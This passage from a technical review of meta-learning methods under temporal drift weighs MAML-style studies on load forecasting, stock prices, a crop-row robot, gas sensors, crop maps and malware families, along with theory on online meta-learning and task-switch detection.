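Their method adapts MAML++, a variant of MAML that also learns the inner step sizes, separately for each layer and each step. In the main experiment, every method made one pass over the support set:

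| Method | Mean squared error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.309 | 76.9% |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.040 | 16.1% |
| MAML++ | 0.035 | 15.0% |

Training from scratch was unlikely to do well, because one pass over at most three months of data is far too little to train a network from random parameters. The comparison with pre-training is more useful. Tsoumplekas and colleagues repeated it with three passes instead of one, and the errors were 0.033 for MAML++ and 0.039 for pre-training. Their longer account (2025) adds three other types of network, each trained on one series at a time, and all did much worse than the pre-trained model. Neither version includes a simple forecast, such as repeating the consumption from the same time a week earlier.

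MAML++'s lead is 12.5% in squared error, which gives large misses more weight, but only about one percentage point in ordinary percentage error. Percentage error favours models that predict too little, because predicting half the true load counts as a 50% error and predicting double counts as 100%. Tsoumplekas and colleagues therefore introduced a measure based on |log(prediction / actual value)|, which treats halving and doubling equally. By that measure, the errors were 14.7% for MAML++ and 15.3% for pre-training.

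MAML++'s lead also depended on the type of outer update. It used first-order updates for the first 50 rounds of meta-training and second-order updates for the remaining 100. When Tsoumplekas and colleagues used only first-order updates, MAML++'s squared error rose to 0.047, worse than pre-training. Temporal MAML uses only first-order updates, so second-order updates might improve it, although the two studies use different networks and data.

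More data from the new customers removed the advantage. These are the squared errors for support sets of different lengths, with the following month as the query set:

| Months of support data | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | MAML++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 7 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

MAML++ did worse with a year of data than with three months. Tsoumplekas and colleagues attribute this to too few inner steps for that much data, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding with bird photographs. Tsoumplekas and colleagues did not test more steps at these lengths, so the crossover at about seven months may partly reflect their settings.

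The monthly results give some evidence about change over time within a series. With three months of support data, MAML++ had the lower squared error in 10 of 14 months. Its largest lead was in November 2021, at 0.038 against 0.062. The support data for that month came from August to October, before the coldest part of the year, so the query period probably differed from them more than usual. But the meta-training period covers two Novembers, including November 2021. The model may have learned how consumption usually changes in November, which would not help it in a winter unlike any in the meta-training data.

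### Stock prices in a later year

*Adapting to the Unknown* (2025) has a longer interval between training and testing. Its first version, from April, uses shares of large American companies in the S&P 500. The researchers build meta-training tasks by grouping similar data with k-means clustering, so that the tasks reflect patterns of market behaviour rather than individual companies.

The test stocks differ from the training stocks, and the test period is later. For prices, training covers the first half of 2021 and testing covers the first half of 2022. For returns, which are relative changes in price, training ends in mid-2022 and testing covers 2023. Both tests leave a gap of about six months between the two periods. The shift in prices was substantial, because American shares rose in the first half of 2021 and fell sharply in the first half of 2022.

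However, the researchers apply the model zero-shot, so it forecasts the new stocks without adapting to them. The inner loop operates only during meta-training. The experiment therefore tests whether meta-training produces a good general forecaster and provides little evidence about adaptation after a shift. Zero-shot forecasting is also an unusual use of MAML, which sacrifices accuracy before adaptation. The task clusters may help the stock model avoid this problem. But the study doesn't compare its predictions with a naive forecast, such as repeating the last known value, which is a strong baseline for prices, so it doesn't show whether they are useful in absolute terms.

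*Few-Shot Financial Time Series Forecasting via Meta-Learning and Temporal Attention* (Wang, 2026) adapts a transformer at test time, using first-order MAML with a single inner step. The model predicts the next 12 closing prices from the previous 24 days. With one support example, its mean squared error was 0.89, compared with 1.63 for the best network trained from scratch. With ten examples, the errors were 0.14 and 0.60.

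These gains are weak evidence because the study uses only five stocks and apparently meta-trains and tests on the same five. It trains on the first 80% of each stock's record and tests on the last 20%. Meta-training can use the first 80% of all five records, while the networks trained from scratch get one to ten examples from a single stock. A network pre-trained on the same five records might have done as well, but Wang did not include one. The paper also describes the query set inconsistently, once as unused training examples and once as unused test examples.

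### The four studies compared

| Study | Test later than meta-training? | Interval | Adapts to test series? | Simple forecast as a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TMAML*, M5 data | Yes | 8 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Tsoumplekas and colleagues | No | Periods overlap | Yes | No |
| *Adapting to the Unknown* | Yes | About 6 months | No | No |
| Wang | Yes, within each stock | None | Yes | No |

None of the four studies tests adaptation after a long interval. The stock study with a six-month interval leaves out the adaptation step. The M5 test includes adaptation to new products, but its scored window comes only eight weeks after training, which is too soon to show what happens when a whole year differs from those in the archive.

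The missing baselines make the reported gains hard to interpret. Temporal MAML usually beat a pre-trained version of the same network, as MAML++ did on electricity load, but it significantly beat the naive forecast in only 2 of 16 comparisons. The load and stock studies compare neural networks only with other neural networks, so a developer can't tell from their results whether any of the networks is worth using.

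## Tests in later years and seasons

The most direct test of MAML on seasonal change uses a farm robot whose camera sees short seedlings early in the season and tall, dense plants a few months later.

### A robot steering between crop rows

A robot that drives beneath the leaves of a crop can't rely on satellite positioning, because the plants weaken and reflect the signal. In *MetaCropFollow*, Woehrle, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) use a robot that steers by camera instead. In each image, a neural network marks the vanishing point of the row and the two points where the edges of the path cross the image's horizontal axis. The triangle between these three points is the ground the robot can drive on.

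The dataset has 28,273 labelled images from 54 days, and each day is classed as early, late or very late in the season. Each day is a separate task, and the model adapts to it by taking three inner steps on a support set of five labelled images. The training set has 13 early days, 29 late days and one very late day.

Standard MAML did not train reliably, even on images from all seasons, so Woehrle and colleagues used MAML++, which learns its inner step sizes and was also used in the load-forecasting study. They also tested ANIL++, which has the same additions but adapts only the last layer. The baseline was the same network with ordinary pre-training, with and without fine-tuning on the same five images.

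In the hardest test, the models trained only on early days. Woehrle and colleagues also used only early images to decide which saved version of each model to keep, as a developer would have to before the late season. The table shows the summed absolute error in the positions of the three points, so lower is better.

| Training days | Model | Early | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | Pre-training, no adaptation | 4.8 | 100.9 | 118.7 |
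| Early only | Pre-training, fine-tuned | 4.9 | 59.7 | 101 |
| Early only | ANIL++ | 2.9 | 76.3 | 93.6 |
| Early only | MAML++ | 2.8 | 28.8 | 43.2 |
| All seasons | Pre-training, no adaptation | 5.7 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| All seasons | Pre-training, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| All seasons | ANIL++ | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| All seasons | MAML++ | 3.9 | 6.8 | 12.3 |

After training on early days, MAML++ had less than half the error of the fine-tuned baseline in both later seasons. But its late-season error was ten times its early-season error, and more than four times its error when the training data included late days. Five images therefore did not make up for the lack of late-season training data. Woehrle and colleagues scored the models on stored images, so the results don't show whether a robot could steer with an error of 28.8.

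ANIL++ did worse than the fine-tuned baseline on late days, which suggests that adapting only the last layer was not enough. The choice of checkpoint also contributed. Other checkpoints from the same training run did almost as well as MAML++ in the later seasons, but the selection rule rejected them because they were slightly worse on early images.

### How much of the lead comes from meta-learning

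Further runs with less data raise doubts about why MAML++ did better. In one run, all 1,636 training images came from a single early day, so MAML++ could not learn from differences between days. It still had a late-season error of 34.3, against 69.0 for the fine-tuned baseline, so most of its lead must come from something other than learning those differences.

One possible explanation is that MAML++ learned its step sizes. The baseline used one fine-tuning step size, 0.1, for the whole network, and with 0.4 its error rose above 160 even on early images. Another possible explanation is that MAML++ trained for longer. It ran 20,000 rounds of four tasks, which used 400,000 support images, plus query images. Ordinary pre-training made 50 passes over its data, or about 82,000 images in the single-day run. The baseline also had no data augmentation, although the navigation system's original training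 used it. Augmentation helped pre-training in Chen and colleagues' image tests and might also help with changing light.

Training on a wider variety of days may help MAML++. With six early days instead of one, and slightly fewer images (1,544), its very late error fell from 73.9 to 26.8, while that of the fine-tuned baseline hardly changed. However, the late error of MAML++ stayed at about 34, and training on all 13 early days gave a higher very late error (43.2) than training on six. Each result seems to come from one trained model, and the published error margins cover only the choice of the five images, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

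Woehrle and colleagues also trained on late days of the season and tested on early ones. With six days of training data, the unadapted baseline had an error of 86.2 when trained on early days and tested on late ones, but only 27.6 in reverse. Testing backwards in time can therefore make a shift look much easier than it is going forwards, which is the direction that matters. MAML++ had the lowest error in both directions.

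The paper describes MAML++ trained on the six late days as roughly matching the unadapted baseline trained on all 23,337 images. This is true for very late images, where the errors were 18.9 and 22.0, but on early images MAML++ had twice the baseline's error (11.4 against 5.7).

In their tuning experiments, adapting on three, five or eight images gave similar results, while adapting on a single image was notably worse. Using first-order updates for more than about 30% of meta-training raised the error in seasons far from the training data. Second-order updates had also mattered for MAML++ in the load-forecasting study.

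### Season, field and crop type change together

The experiment does not isolate the effect of season, because Woehrle and colleagues divided the days only by stage of season, and the images also differ in field, crop type, soil and lighting. If the early images came mostly from one crop or a few fields, part of the error on late days would come from the new place or plant. To separate these causes, a researcher would need images of the same fields throughout a season, or several fields at the same stage of growth.

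The small number of test days is another weakness. The training set uses 43 of the 54 days, so if no day appears in two sets, only 11 remain for validation and testing across all three seasons. Even with thousands of images, so few days cover only a few weather and light conditions.

The split also follows the stage of the season rather than the calendar. It tests how well models perform on older plants, but not whether a model meta-trained on several full seasons would adapt to an unusual one. The all-season runs come closer to testing this for days like those in training. In those runs, MAML++ did only slightly better on late days, with an error of 6.8 against 7.7 for the baseline without fine-tuning.

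### Gas sensors in later weeks

*Meta-LSQ* (2026) includes a test of MAML on gas sensor calibration, in which the test weeks come after the training weeks. Cheap gas sensors need regular recalibration because the relation between their readings and the actual gas concentration changes with temperature, humidity and age. Each week is a task, in which a model fits the calibration curve from a few reference measurements. The data cover 53 to 56 weeks for each of four gases.

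The competing method, Meta-LSQ, learns typical curve coefficients from earlier weeks, as MAML learns an initialisation. It then calculates the best fit for the new week directly instead of taking a few gradient steps as MAML does. MAML had the higher error for carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide in all five repetitions, and the two methods were level for benzene.

This fits the toy model of drift, where the usual step was too small after the shift. A direct solution avoids that problem when the model is a simple curve, but no such formula exists for adapting all the layers of a neural network. The comparison shows that another meta-learning method can handle drift better than MAML, but not whether MAML beats ordinary pre-training on later weeks. The data cover about a year, so each season appears roughly once, and the test can't show how well either method works in a second winter.

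### Wild-Time: accuracy on later data

Studies without MAML give a better idea of how much accuracy a model can lose over time. Wild-Time, the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, has five dated datasets and six prediction tasks. Its main test trains each model on data up to a fixed date and scores it on all later data. The split falls at 1970 for the portraits, after 2013 for the hospital records, and after 2015 for the satellite images and news headlines.

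The table shows results for ordinary training on all the earlier data. The third column gives scores on examples held out at random from the training years. Scores are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, which use AUC.

| Data and prediction | Years | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| School yearbook portraits: gender | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Satellite images: 62 types of land use | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
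| Hospital records: readmission within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Hospital records: death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| News headlines: 11 topics | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Titles of research preprints: 172 subjects | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the six scores in the table fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. Neither figure shows how much accuracy a typical model loses, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially and changed gradually.

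They compared 13 methods:

- Ordinary training fits one model to all the earlier data together.
- Four methods train on the years in order. One simply continues training each year, and the other three (EWC, SI and A-GEM) also try to preserve what the model learned from earlier years.
- Five methods (CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO, LISA and mixup) try to learn patterns that hold across periods or groups, or blend training examples to make the model less dependent on accidental cues.
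- SimCLR and SwaV learn image features without labels.
- SWA averages the parameters from several points in one training run.

None of the 13 methods is gradient-based meta-learning. In the main test, no model receives labels from the later years, so the test measures how well models perform in those years without adaptation. Yao and colleagues call one method "fine-tuning", but they mean continuing to train through the earlier years in order, not adapting to a support set from the test period.

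No method was consistently better than ordinary training. The best scores on the six tasks came from five different methods, and ordinary training was best on satellite images, by 0.01 points. Training on the years in order raised accuracy on preprint titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, probably because recent titles then had more influence on the model. On satellite images, it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 44.3%.

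Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. Each result is an average of three runs, and the scores for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6 points on the portraits and 9 on deaths in hospital. SWA's lead of nearly 5 points on the portraits is less than one standard deviation.

Wild-Time's portraits would allow a direct test of MAML, with each year treated as a task. A researcher could meta-train a model on the years before 1970, adapt it to each later year with five labelled portraits from each of the two classes, and fine-tune a pre-trained network on the same ten portraits for comparison.

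### What an average over future years hides

Accuracy can drop on later data because the model is out of date or because the later data are harder for any model to classify. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate these causes by comparing an old model with one trained on the later period.

Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained on data from year t and tested on year τ. The ratio

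g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

is the share of an up-to-date model's accuracy that the old model still achieves, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the agency's 2023 model scores 60% on the fields of 2024. If a model trained on 2024 fields scores 80%, the ratio is 0.75 and better adaptation could recover a good deal. If it scores only 63%, the ratio is about 0.95, and even perfect adaptation would gain little.

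Iovine and colleagues build three measures from these accuracies:

- The *temporal adaptation score* divides the old model's average accuracy over the next n years by the average accuracy of models trained on each of those years.
- The *stability horizon* is the largest number of years ahead at which g is still above a chosen threshold.
- The *drift horizon* is the number of years until the accumulated change in the model's accuracy passes a chosen limit.

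In the yearbook portraits, a model trained on data from around 1970 scored about 99% on its own period and 77% on the following years. Its temporal adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that up-to-date models would have averaged about 86% (77/0.9). Roughly 13 of the 22 points would therefore have been lost even with new training data, and about 9 were lost because of the model's age. Iovine and colleagues found that the two classes increasingly overlap in later decades, perhaps because students' appearance became more varied.

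Average accuracy also doesn't show when the losses occur. In Wild-Time, models trained in the ordinary way averaged 79.5% on the later portraits but only 63.1% in the worst period. Their accuracy did not fall steadily with time, since they did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. If accuracy on crop data varied in the same way, a good average over five future years could include one year when the map was useless.

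These measures also have weaknesses. On the satellite images, SI had a higher temporal adaptation score than continued training (80.1% against 75.9%) but slightly lower average accuracy on later years (26.8% against 27.1%). Each method is scored relative to an up-to-date version of itself, so a method can score well because retraining it brings little benefit. A developer choosing between methods should therefore also compare their accuracies.

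The stability horizon for the satellite images used a threshold of 0.6, so a model counts as stable even after losing up to 40% of the achievable accuracy. The drift horizon does not use the ratio, so it doesn't distinguish an outdated model from a harder year, and it counts improvements in accuracy as drift. Most methods had a drift horizon of about six years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit. But their tests cover only six years ahead, and they record a 7 when a model has not passed the drift threshold by then. For continued training, eight of the ten values were 7, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test.

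The temporal adaptation score tests the old model without giving it new data, so despite its name it does not measure few-shot adaptation. If the numerator were instead the model's accuracy after adapting on twenty labelled fields, the score would show how much of the achievable accuracy those labels recover. A developer could calculate this only in retrospect, because it requires a large labelled set from the new year.

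### Crop maps from another year

Two recent studies apply crop classifiers to other years without adapting them, and neither uses meta-learning. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2023 satellite data and tested them on 2022 data at three sites in the American Midwest, each about 185 by 170 km. The classes are maize, soybean and everything else.

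At two of the sites, crops grew on a similar schedule in both years, and the best transferred models were nearly as accurate as models trained on thousands of labels from 2022. The third site had a cool, wet spring in 2022 followed by drought, which delayed plant growth compared with 2023. Every transferred model lost accuracy there, though neural networks generally lost less than random forests. Transfer accuracy therefore depended on how much the two growing seasons differed.

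Long and colleagues then trained a model for the third site on 2021 and 2023 together, keeping the total number of examples the same. Accuracy rose for all three classes, so at this site a second year of data helped more than additional examples from the first. This supports counting an archive's years as well as its fields, but the experiment had the advantage of training on the years before and after the test year. The main test also runs backwards in time, and in the robot images that direction made the shift look easier.

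The labels also make the test easier. Long and colleagues kept maize and soybean pixels only if the official crop map showed a consistent pattern over eight years, such as soybean every second year. This removes many mapping errors, but it also removes fields where the farmer changed plans, which are probably among the harder ones to classify in an unusual season. They tested fine-tuning only between regions, so the study doesn't show how many labels from 2022 would have been needed to reverse the losses at the third site.

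In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) reported more stable results over six years. They used AlphaEarth, a large pre-trained model that summarises a year of satellite data as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square. They left this model unchanged and trained random forests on its output to separate cultivated from uncultivated land in Maine, USA, with one classifier for each year from 2018 to 2023. They tested each classifier on all six years, using areas kept out of training.

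The classifier trained on 2023 data had an overall accuracy between 92.5% and 93.8% in every year. About 82% of the test pixels are uncultivated, so *balanced accuracy* is more informative. It is the average of the share of cultivated land and the share of uncultivated land that the classifier recognises, and a map with no cultivated land would score 50%. Balanced accuracy was between 90.6% and 91.8% when the training and test years matched, and between about 86% and 92% across all combinations of years. In this case, a fixed representation and an ordinary classifier transferred well without meta-learning or new labels.

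The agency's task is harder in several ways. Most cultivated land stays cultivated from year to year, while the crop on it often changes. Concept shift is also less likely to make farmland look like forest than to make wheat look like barley. Each classifier trained on about 8.6 million labelled pixels. AlphaEarth's numbers summarise a full calendar year, so they would not be ready for a map in June.

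Mughees and colleagues suggest that representations that change little between years may transfer well because they are less sensitive to change, which would make a new crop harder to detect. Good transfer between years also doesn't guarantee good transfer between places. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, found that simple features from the satellite series worked better across countries than the output of large pre-trained models.

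A very simple classifier also did well on AlphaEarth's output. Mughees and colleagues averaged each of the 64 numbers within each class and assigned every pixel to the class with the closer average. This classified 90.2% of pixels correctly within a single year. The method needs far fewer labels than a random forest when the representation already separates the classes. A few-label method for recognising new malware uses the same idea.

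### New malware from ten samples

Malware classifiers assign harmful programs to families. Their data change quickly because malware writers alter their programs to avoid detection. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) adapts a classifier to such changes from as few as ten samples, without gradient steps.

FARM first trains an encoder, a network that turns each program's features into 32 numbers. The training examples come in threes: a program a, another program p from the same family, and a program n from a different family. Writing D for the squared distance between two encoded programs, the main part of the loss is

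max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

This term is zero once n is at least the margin m farther from a than p is. Training therefore pulls members of a family together and pushes other families away. A second part of the loss makes the encoder keep enough information to reconstruct the original features.

FARM flags a new program if it lies too far from every known group. When at least ten flagged programs form a dense cluster, FARM averages their encoded values to get a prototype, a reference point for classifying later programs. An analyst still has to identify the cluster's family. If the family is already known, the prototype becomes an additional reference point for it.

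MAML adapts by changing the network's parameters, so the features of a given program can change, whereas FARM keeps the encoder fixed and only adds reference points. Averaging needs no step size and can't overfit the way gradient steps can, but it also can't separate two families that the encoder places together. FARM resembles prototypical networks and is even more restricted than ANIL.

Guldemir and colleagues tested FARM on Windows malware from a collection that covers 2012 to 2022. They trained the encoder on early samples from eight families, then tested it on 500 newer samples from each. This is a chronological test within each family, with the classes unchanged. (They call the change covariate drift, but it would be concept shift in the taxonomy used for the crop example.)

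Without adaptation, the classifier assigned 81% of the newer samples to the right family. New prototypes raised the average F1 score from 0.90 to 0.95 on the newer samples and the original period's test samples combined. Most of the gain came from three families, one of which had the largest increase, from 0.72 to 0.86. Families that had barely changed gained almost nothing. The evaluation apparently includes the samples used to form the prototypes, which would raise the scores slightly.

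A second test used eight families absent from training, so it is closer to the image benchmarks with new classes than to a test of later years. Guldemir and colleagues added one family at a time, and FARM reached an average F1 score of 0.85. In practice, several new families may appear at once, which would make the flagged programs harder to group. In the more usual few-shot test, which required distinguishing all eight new families, accuracy was 64.9% with one labelled sample per family, 76.8% with ten and 77.8% with twenty.

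The vobfus family shows the limit of a fixed encoder. Vobfus programs often install malware from two families in the training data, and the encoder placed vobfus close to those families. The F1 score for vobfus was about 0.6 with a prototype alone and 0.99 after Guldemir and colleagues retrained the encoder with at least 100 samples. Retraining also raised the average for all eight families to 0.94. They did not compare FARM with MAML or with fine-tuning the encoder on the same ten samples, so the study can't show whether gradient steps would have separated vobfus with fewer samples.

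### Other ways to update a malware classifier

Instead of using a prototype, one can train a new model or continue training the old one. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) reports that neither works best when only a few new samples are available. It proposes learning features that stay the same before and after the change, so that the model needs less correction from the new samples.

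*AndroTruth* (2025) trains Meta-MAMC, a meta-learning method for Android malware, only on samples from before a split date, then tests it on later samples from known families. Accuracy was near 3% with the split at 2020 or 2021 and 75.6% with the split at 2022, but the average F1 score, which counts every family equally, stayed at about 20% or less. A few large families probably account for most of the correct answers. Because the models did not train on later samples, these results are evidence about how well meta-trained models hold up over time, rather than how well they adapt.

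Labels are scarce in all these applications, and Woehrle and colleagues describe the need to label new images in every new environment as a drawback of MAML. They suggest an inner loop that learns from unlabelled images instead. *MADCAT* (2025) takes a similar approach to malware, but without MAML. Its network continues to train on new samples by reconstructing features hidden from it, which needs no labels. After initial training on data from 2012 to 2014, its F1 score stayed steady in monthly tests from 2015 to 2018, while a fixed model's gradually declined.

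The experiment did use labels to balance harmful and harmless programs in the adaptation data. A defender would not have those labels in advance. Harmless programs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so in practice the method would have to adapt to a much less even mix.

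## Methods that train on tasks in time order

The farm robot's model adapted to each day with images from that same day, so meta-training would have worked equally well with the days shuffled. Other methods use the order. The most direct version trains the model to adapt on data from one period and perform well on the next, as it will need to in use.

### Adapting on one period and scoring on the next

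Write S_t and Q_t for the support and query sets from period t, and L(θ; S_t) for the loss on a set. MAML's standard objective takes both sets from the same period:

minimise over θ: Σ L(θ − α∇L(θ; S_t); Q_t)

The *next-period objective* changes only the query set:

minimise over θ: Σ L(θ − α∇L(θ; S_t); Q_{t+1})

During meta-training, the agency would adapt its model on fields from 2022 and score it on fields from 2023. Afterward, it could adapt the model on its 2023 labels and map 2024 without visiting any fields that year, which would help if new labels came too late for the June map. (Temporal MAML does something similar over short windows of one sales record.) But the archive covers only five years, so it contains just four pairs of consecutive years.

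The effect appears in a one-parameter example where the loss in each year is ½(θ − c)² and the best value c is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the years 2019 to 2023. An inner step of size α moves θ a fraction α of the way to c. With α = 0.5, the standard objective sets the starting point to 2, the average of the five values. The next-period objective sets it to 3.5, because it compares θ after each step with the following year's best value.

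The developer can also change the step size. With α = 0.9, the best starting point for the next-period objective is 11.5, far beyond any value in the archive. One step then gives 1.15 + 0.9c, which is close to c + 1, so the starting point supplies the yearly rise. The table shows how each model does in 2024 after adapting on 2023 data.

| Procedure | Value used in 2024 | Loss if c rises to 5 | Loss if c falls to 3 |
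|---|---|---|---|
| Standard objective, step of 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Next-period objective, step of 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Next-period objective, step of 0.9 | 4.75 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
| Best value for 2023, unchanged | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the larger step, the model learns the trend, which helps greatly while the trend lasts and hurts when it reverses. With the smaller step, the model does worse than simply using last year's best value if the trend continues, so a developer should include that baseline in any test.

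### Failing legs and improving opponents

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, used the next-period objective for simulated robots that learn from rewards. Each round of meta-training uses pairs of consecutive tasks:

1. The robot attempts the first task with its initial parameters θ.
2. It takes three gradient steps on that experience, each with its own learned step size.
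3. It attempts the second task with the adapted parameters, and the result is the training signal for both θ and the step sizes.

Every adaptation starts from the initial parameters θ, because carrying the adapted parameters from task to task made training unstable. When deployed, the robot meets each task only once and acts with its adapted parameters, but the update formula assumes experience collected with θ. Al-Shedivat and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to attempts that would have been more likely under θ.

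In the first experiment, a six-legged robot had to run while two of its legs gradually lost power, from full strength in the first episode to none in the seventh. There are 15 ways to choose two legs; 12 were used for training and three for testing. The meta-learned robot ran worse than the robots it was compared with in the first episode, caught up after one or two more, and was well ahead by the sixth and seventh. Continuing ordinary training during the test was no better than not adapting, and sometimes worse.

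The test legs were new to the robot, but they weakened on the same schedule as in training. A robot whose legs failed suddenly, or recovered, would have been a harder test of adaptation. The comparison also does not include a version of MAML with the standard objective, so part of the gain may come from meta-learning in general rather than from scoring on the next episode.

In the second experiment, robots wrestled against opponents that improved from round to round. An opponent trained on 90 episodes between versions, while the robot under test had three episodes per round to adapt. Meta-learned robots usually raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the win rates of the other robots often fell. With more than 50 episodes per round, however, continued ordinary training became competitive. The meta-learned robots gained almost nothing from the extra episodes because they always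 took three gradient steps, a limit that may also have hurt MAML++ in load forecasting. The meta-learned robots had again trained on the kind of change they faced in testing, since the training and test opponents had all improved by playing against themselves with the same algorithm.

### Online meta-learning and regret

The agency will not meta-train once and then stop. Each year it can label some fields, adapt, make its map, and add the year to the archive. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, study this routine. Their method, *follow the meta leader*, chooses the initialisation that would have worked best on all the tasks so far:

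θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises f_1(U_1(θ)) + … + f_t(U_t(θ))

Here U_k(θ) is the result of adapting θ to task k, and f_k is the expected loss on that task. Adaptation and scoring use data from the same task, so this is the standard objective applied to a growing archive.

The tasks need not come from any fixed distribution, so the guarantee is about *regret*:

Regret after T tasks = Σ f_t(U_t(θ_t)) − min_θ Σ f_t(U_t(θ))

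The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss of the best single initialisation, chosen with knowledge of all T tasks and also adapted to each one.

Finn and colleagues prove that, with one inner step, regret grows no faster than (32G²/μ) log T, up to a constant factor, where G is the largest slope of the loss and μ its smallest curvature. The average regret per task therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the order of the tasks. The conditions are much like those of Fallah and colleagues, including strong convexity, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2019) address non-convex losses in *No-regret Non-convex Online Meta-Learning*.

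A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. Suppose c in the one-parameter example rises by 1 every year for 50 years. With a step of 0.5, even the best fixed starting point has an average loss of about 26, compared with 0.25 over the first five years, because no starting point suits all 50 years. A learner with zero regret would have the same average loss of about 26.

The guarantee is also informative only after many tasks. With G = μ = 1, no loss in the one-parameter model can exceed 0.5. If we take the factor of 32 literally, the bound on average regret for the agency's 500 tasks is 0.40, so it rules out very little.

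In *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, Balcan, Khodak and Talwalkar (2019) show for convex losses that a meta-learner does better than it would by learning each task separately if the tasks are similar, meaning that their best parameters lie close together. One version of their method starts each task from the average of the best parameters for earlier tasks. If the best parameters moved steadily in one direction, that average would fall further behind the current best parameters each year.

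### Tasks in sequence, but in random order

For neural networks, Finn and colleagues keep all past data and continue MAML training on tasks drawn evenly from it. They tested this on three sequences of image tasks and report the results in plots:

- In 56 tasks, the model had to recognise handwritten digits with a particular background colour, size and rotation. It needed fewer and fewer examples to reach 90% accuracy as it met more tasks, and it learned faster than a pre-trained network with fine-tuning.
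- In a series of 5-way tasks with small photographs, it learned from fewer examples than training from scratch, but the two were about level after 2,000 examples. A version that adapted only the final layer did not do well on all the tasks.
- In 90 tasks, it had to predict the position and angle of an object on a table, and it solved many of them with ten images. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network was no better than using one network trained on all the data so far, including the new task.

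The tasks in all three sequences came in random order, so later tasks did not differ systematically from earlier ones. The experiments therefore test whether the learner benefits from experience, but not whether it can track drift.

Storing all past data and retraining on it takes more storage and compute as the archive grows. Continuing meta-training on only the newest data requires less of both. Yap, Ritter and Barber (2021), in *Addressing Catastrophic Forgetting in Few-Shot Problems*, tried this with MAML on a sequence of five image datasets. MAML trained this way was the most accurate method on each new dataset but lost much of its ability to adapt to the earlier ones. Yap et al. reduced this *forgetting* by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier datasets. A stronger penalty preserved more of the old ability but made new datasets harder to learn.

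How much forgetting matters depends on the pattern of drift. Under a steady trend, the agency would lose little if its model forgot 2019. But if 2019 was a drought year and another drought arrives, the agency would most need the tasks its model has forgotten.

### When nobody marks the change

These methods depend on identifying where one task ends and the next begins. A new calendar year starts on a known date, but the week when a warm spring begins to change how wheat looks has to be inferred. A model that misses a change keeps adapting from parameters that no longer suit the data, while one that detects changes too often keeps discarding what it has just learned.

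*Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents LEEDS, a method that uses the loss to detect task switches. When new labelled data arrive, LEEDS measures the current model's loss on them. If the loss is below a threshold, the task is probably the same, so the model continues from its current parameters. LEEDS treats a higher loss as a switch and restarts adaptation from the shared initialisation. A second test uses the strength of the network's outputs to judge whether the data resemble those from meta-training. If they don't, LEEDS updates the initialisation with every new batch, so that it learns the unfamiliar kind of task faster.

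They meta-trained on Omniglot characters, then ran 10,000 rounds in which the task stayed the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. Half of the new tasks came from Omniglot and half from two other collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of clothing. CMAML++ in the table is an earlier method with its own detector.

| Method | Omniglot characters | Digits | Clothing |
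|---|---|---|---|
| LEEDS | 99.4% | 96.4% | 82.9% |
| CMAML++ | 98.8% | 92.5% | 76.2% |
| MAML | 95.1% | 62.0% | 54.7% |
| ANIL | 96.5% | 42.1% | 40.1% |

LEEDS has an advantage over MAML and ANIL because it keeps learning during the test. ANIL, which adapts only the last layer, scored no lower than MAML on the familiar collection but 15 to 20 points lower on the unfamiliar ones. That loss is much larger than in most of the earlier comparisons of frozen and adapted features.

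On two other benchmarks, the detector found over 99% of the switches, and 92% to 97% of its alarms were correct. But these switches replaced the whole task at once, which makes the loss jump. In a slow drift, the loss may rise gradually, and this kind of detector could go a long time without raising an alarm.

The theory of Sow and colleagues explains why small changes are a problem. They compare the learner with the best parameters for each task separately, a harder standard than the best fixed initialisation. Their bound on the expected regret per task is, up to a constant factor,

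(σ² + (log T)/T) / (1 − ρ²) + R^(2 − c·g²/(2M²))

In the first term, σ² is the variance of the best parameters across the T tasks, and ρ, which is below 1, describes how much of the distance to them remains after an adaptation step. The second term is the loss from detection errors over R rounds, where M is the largest possible loss and g is the guaranteed gap between a model's loss on the wrong task and its loss on its own task. Each adaptation uses c log R examples. When tasks are more similar, σ² is smaller, which shrinks the first term, but g is also smaller, which increases the second.

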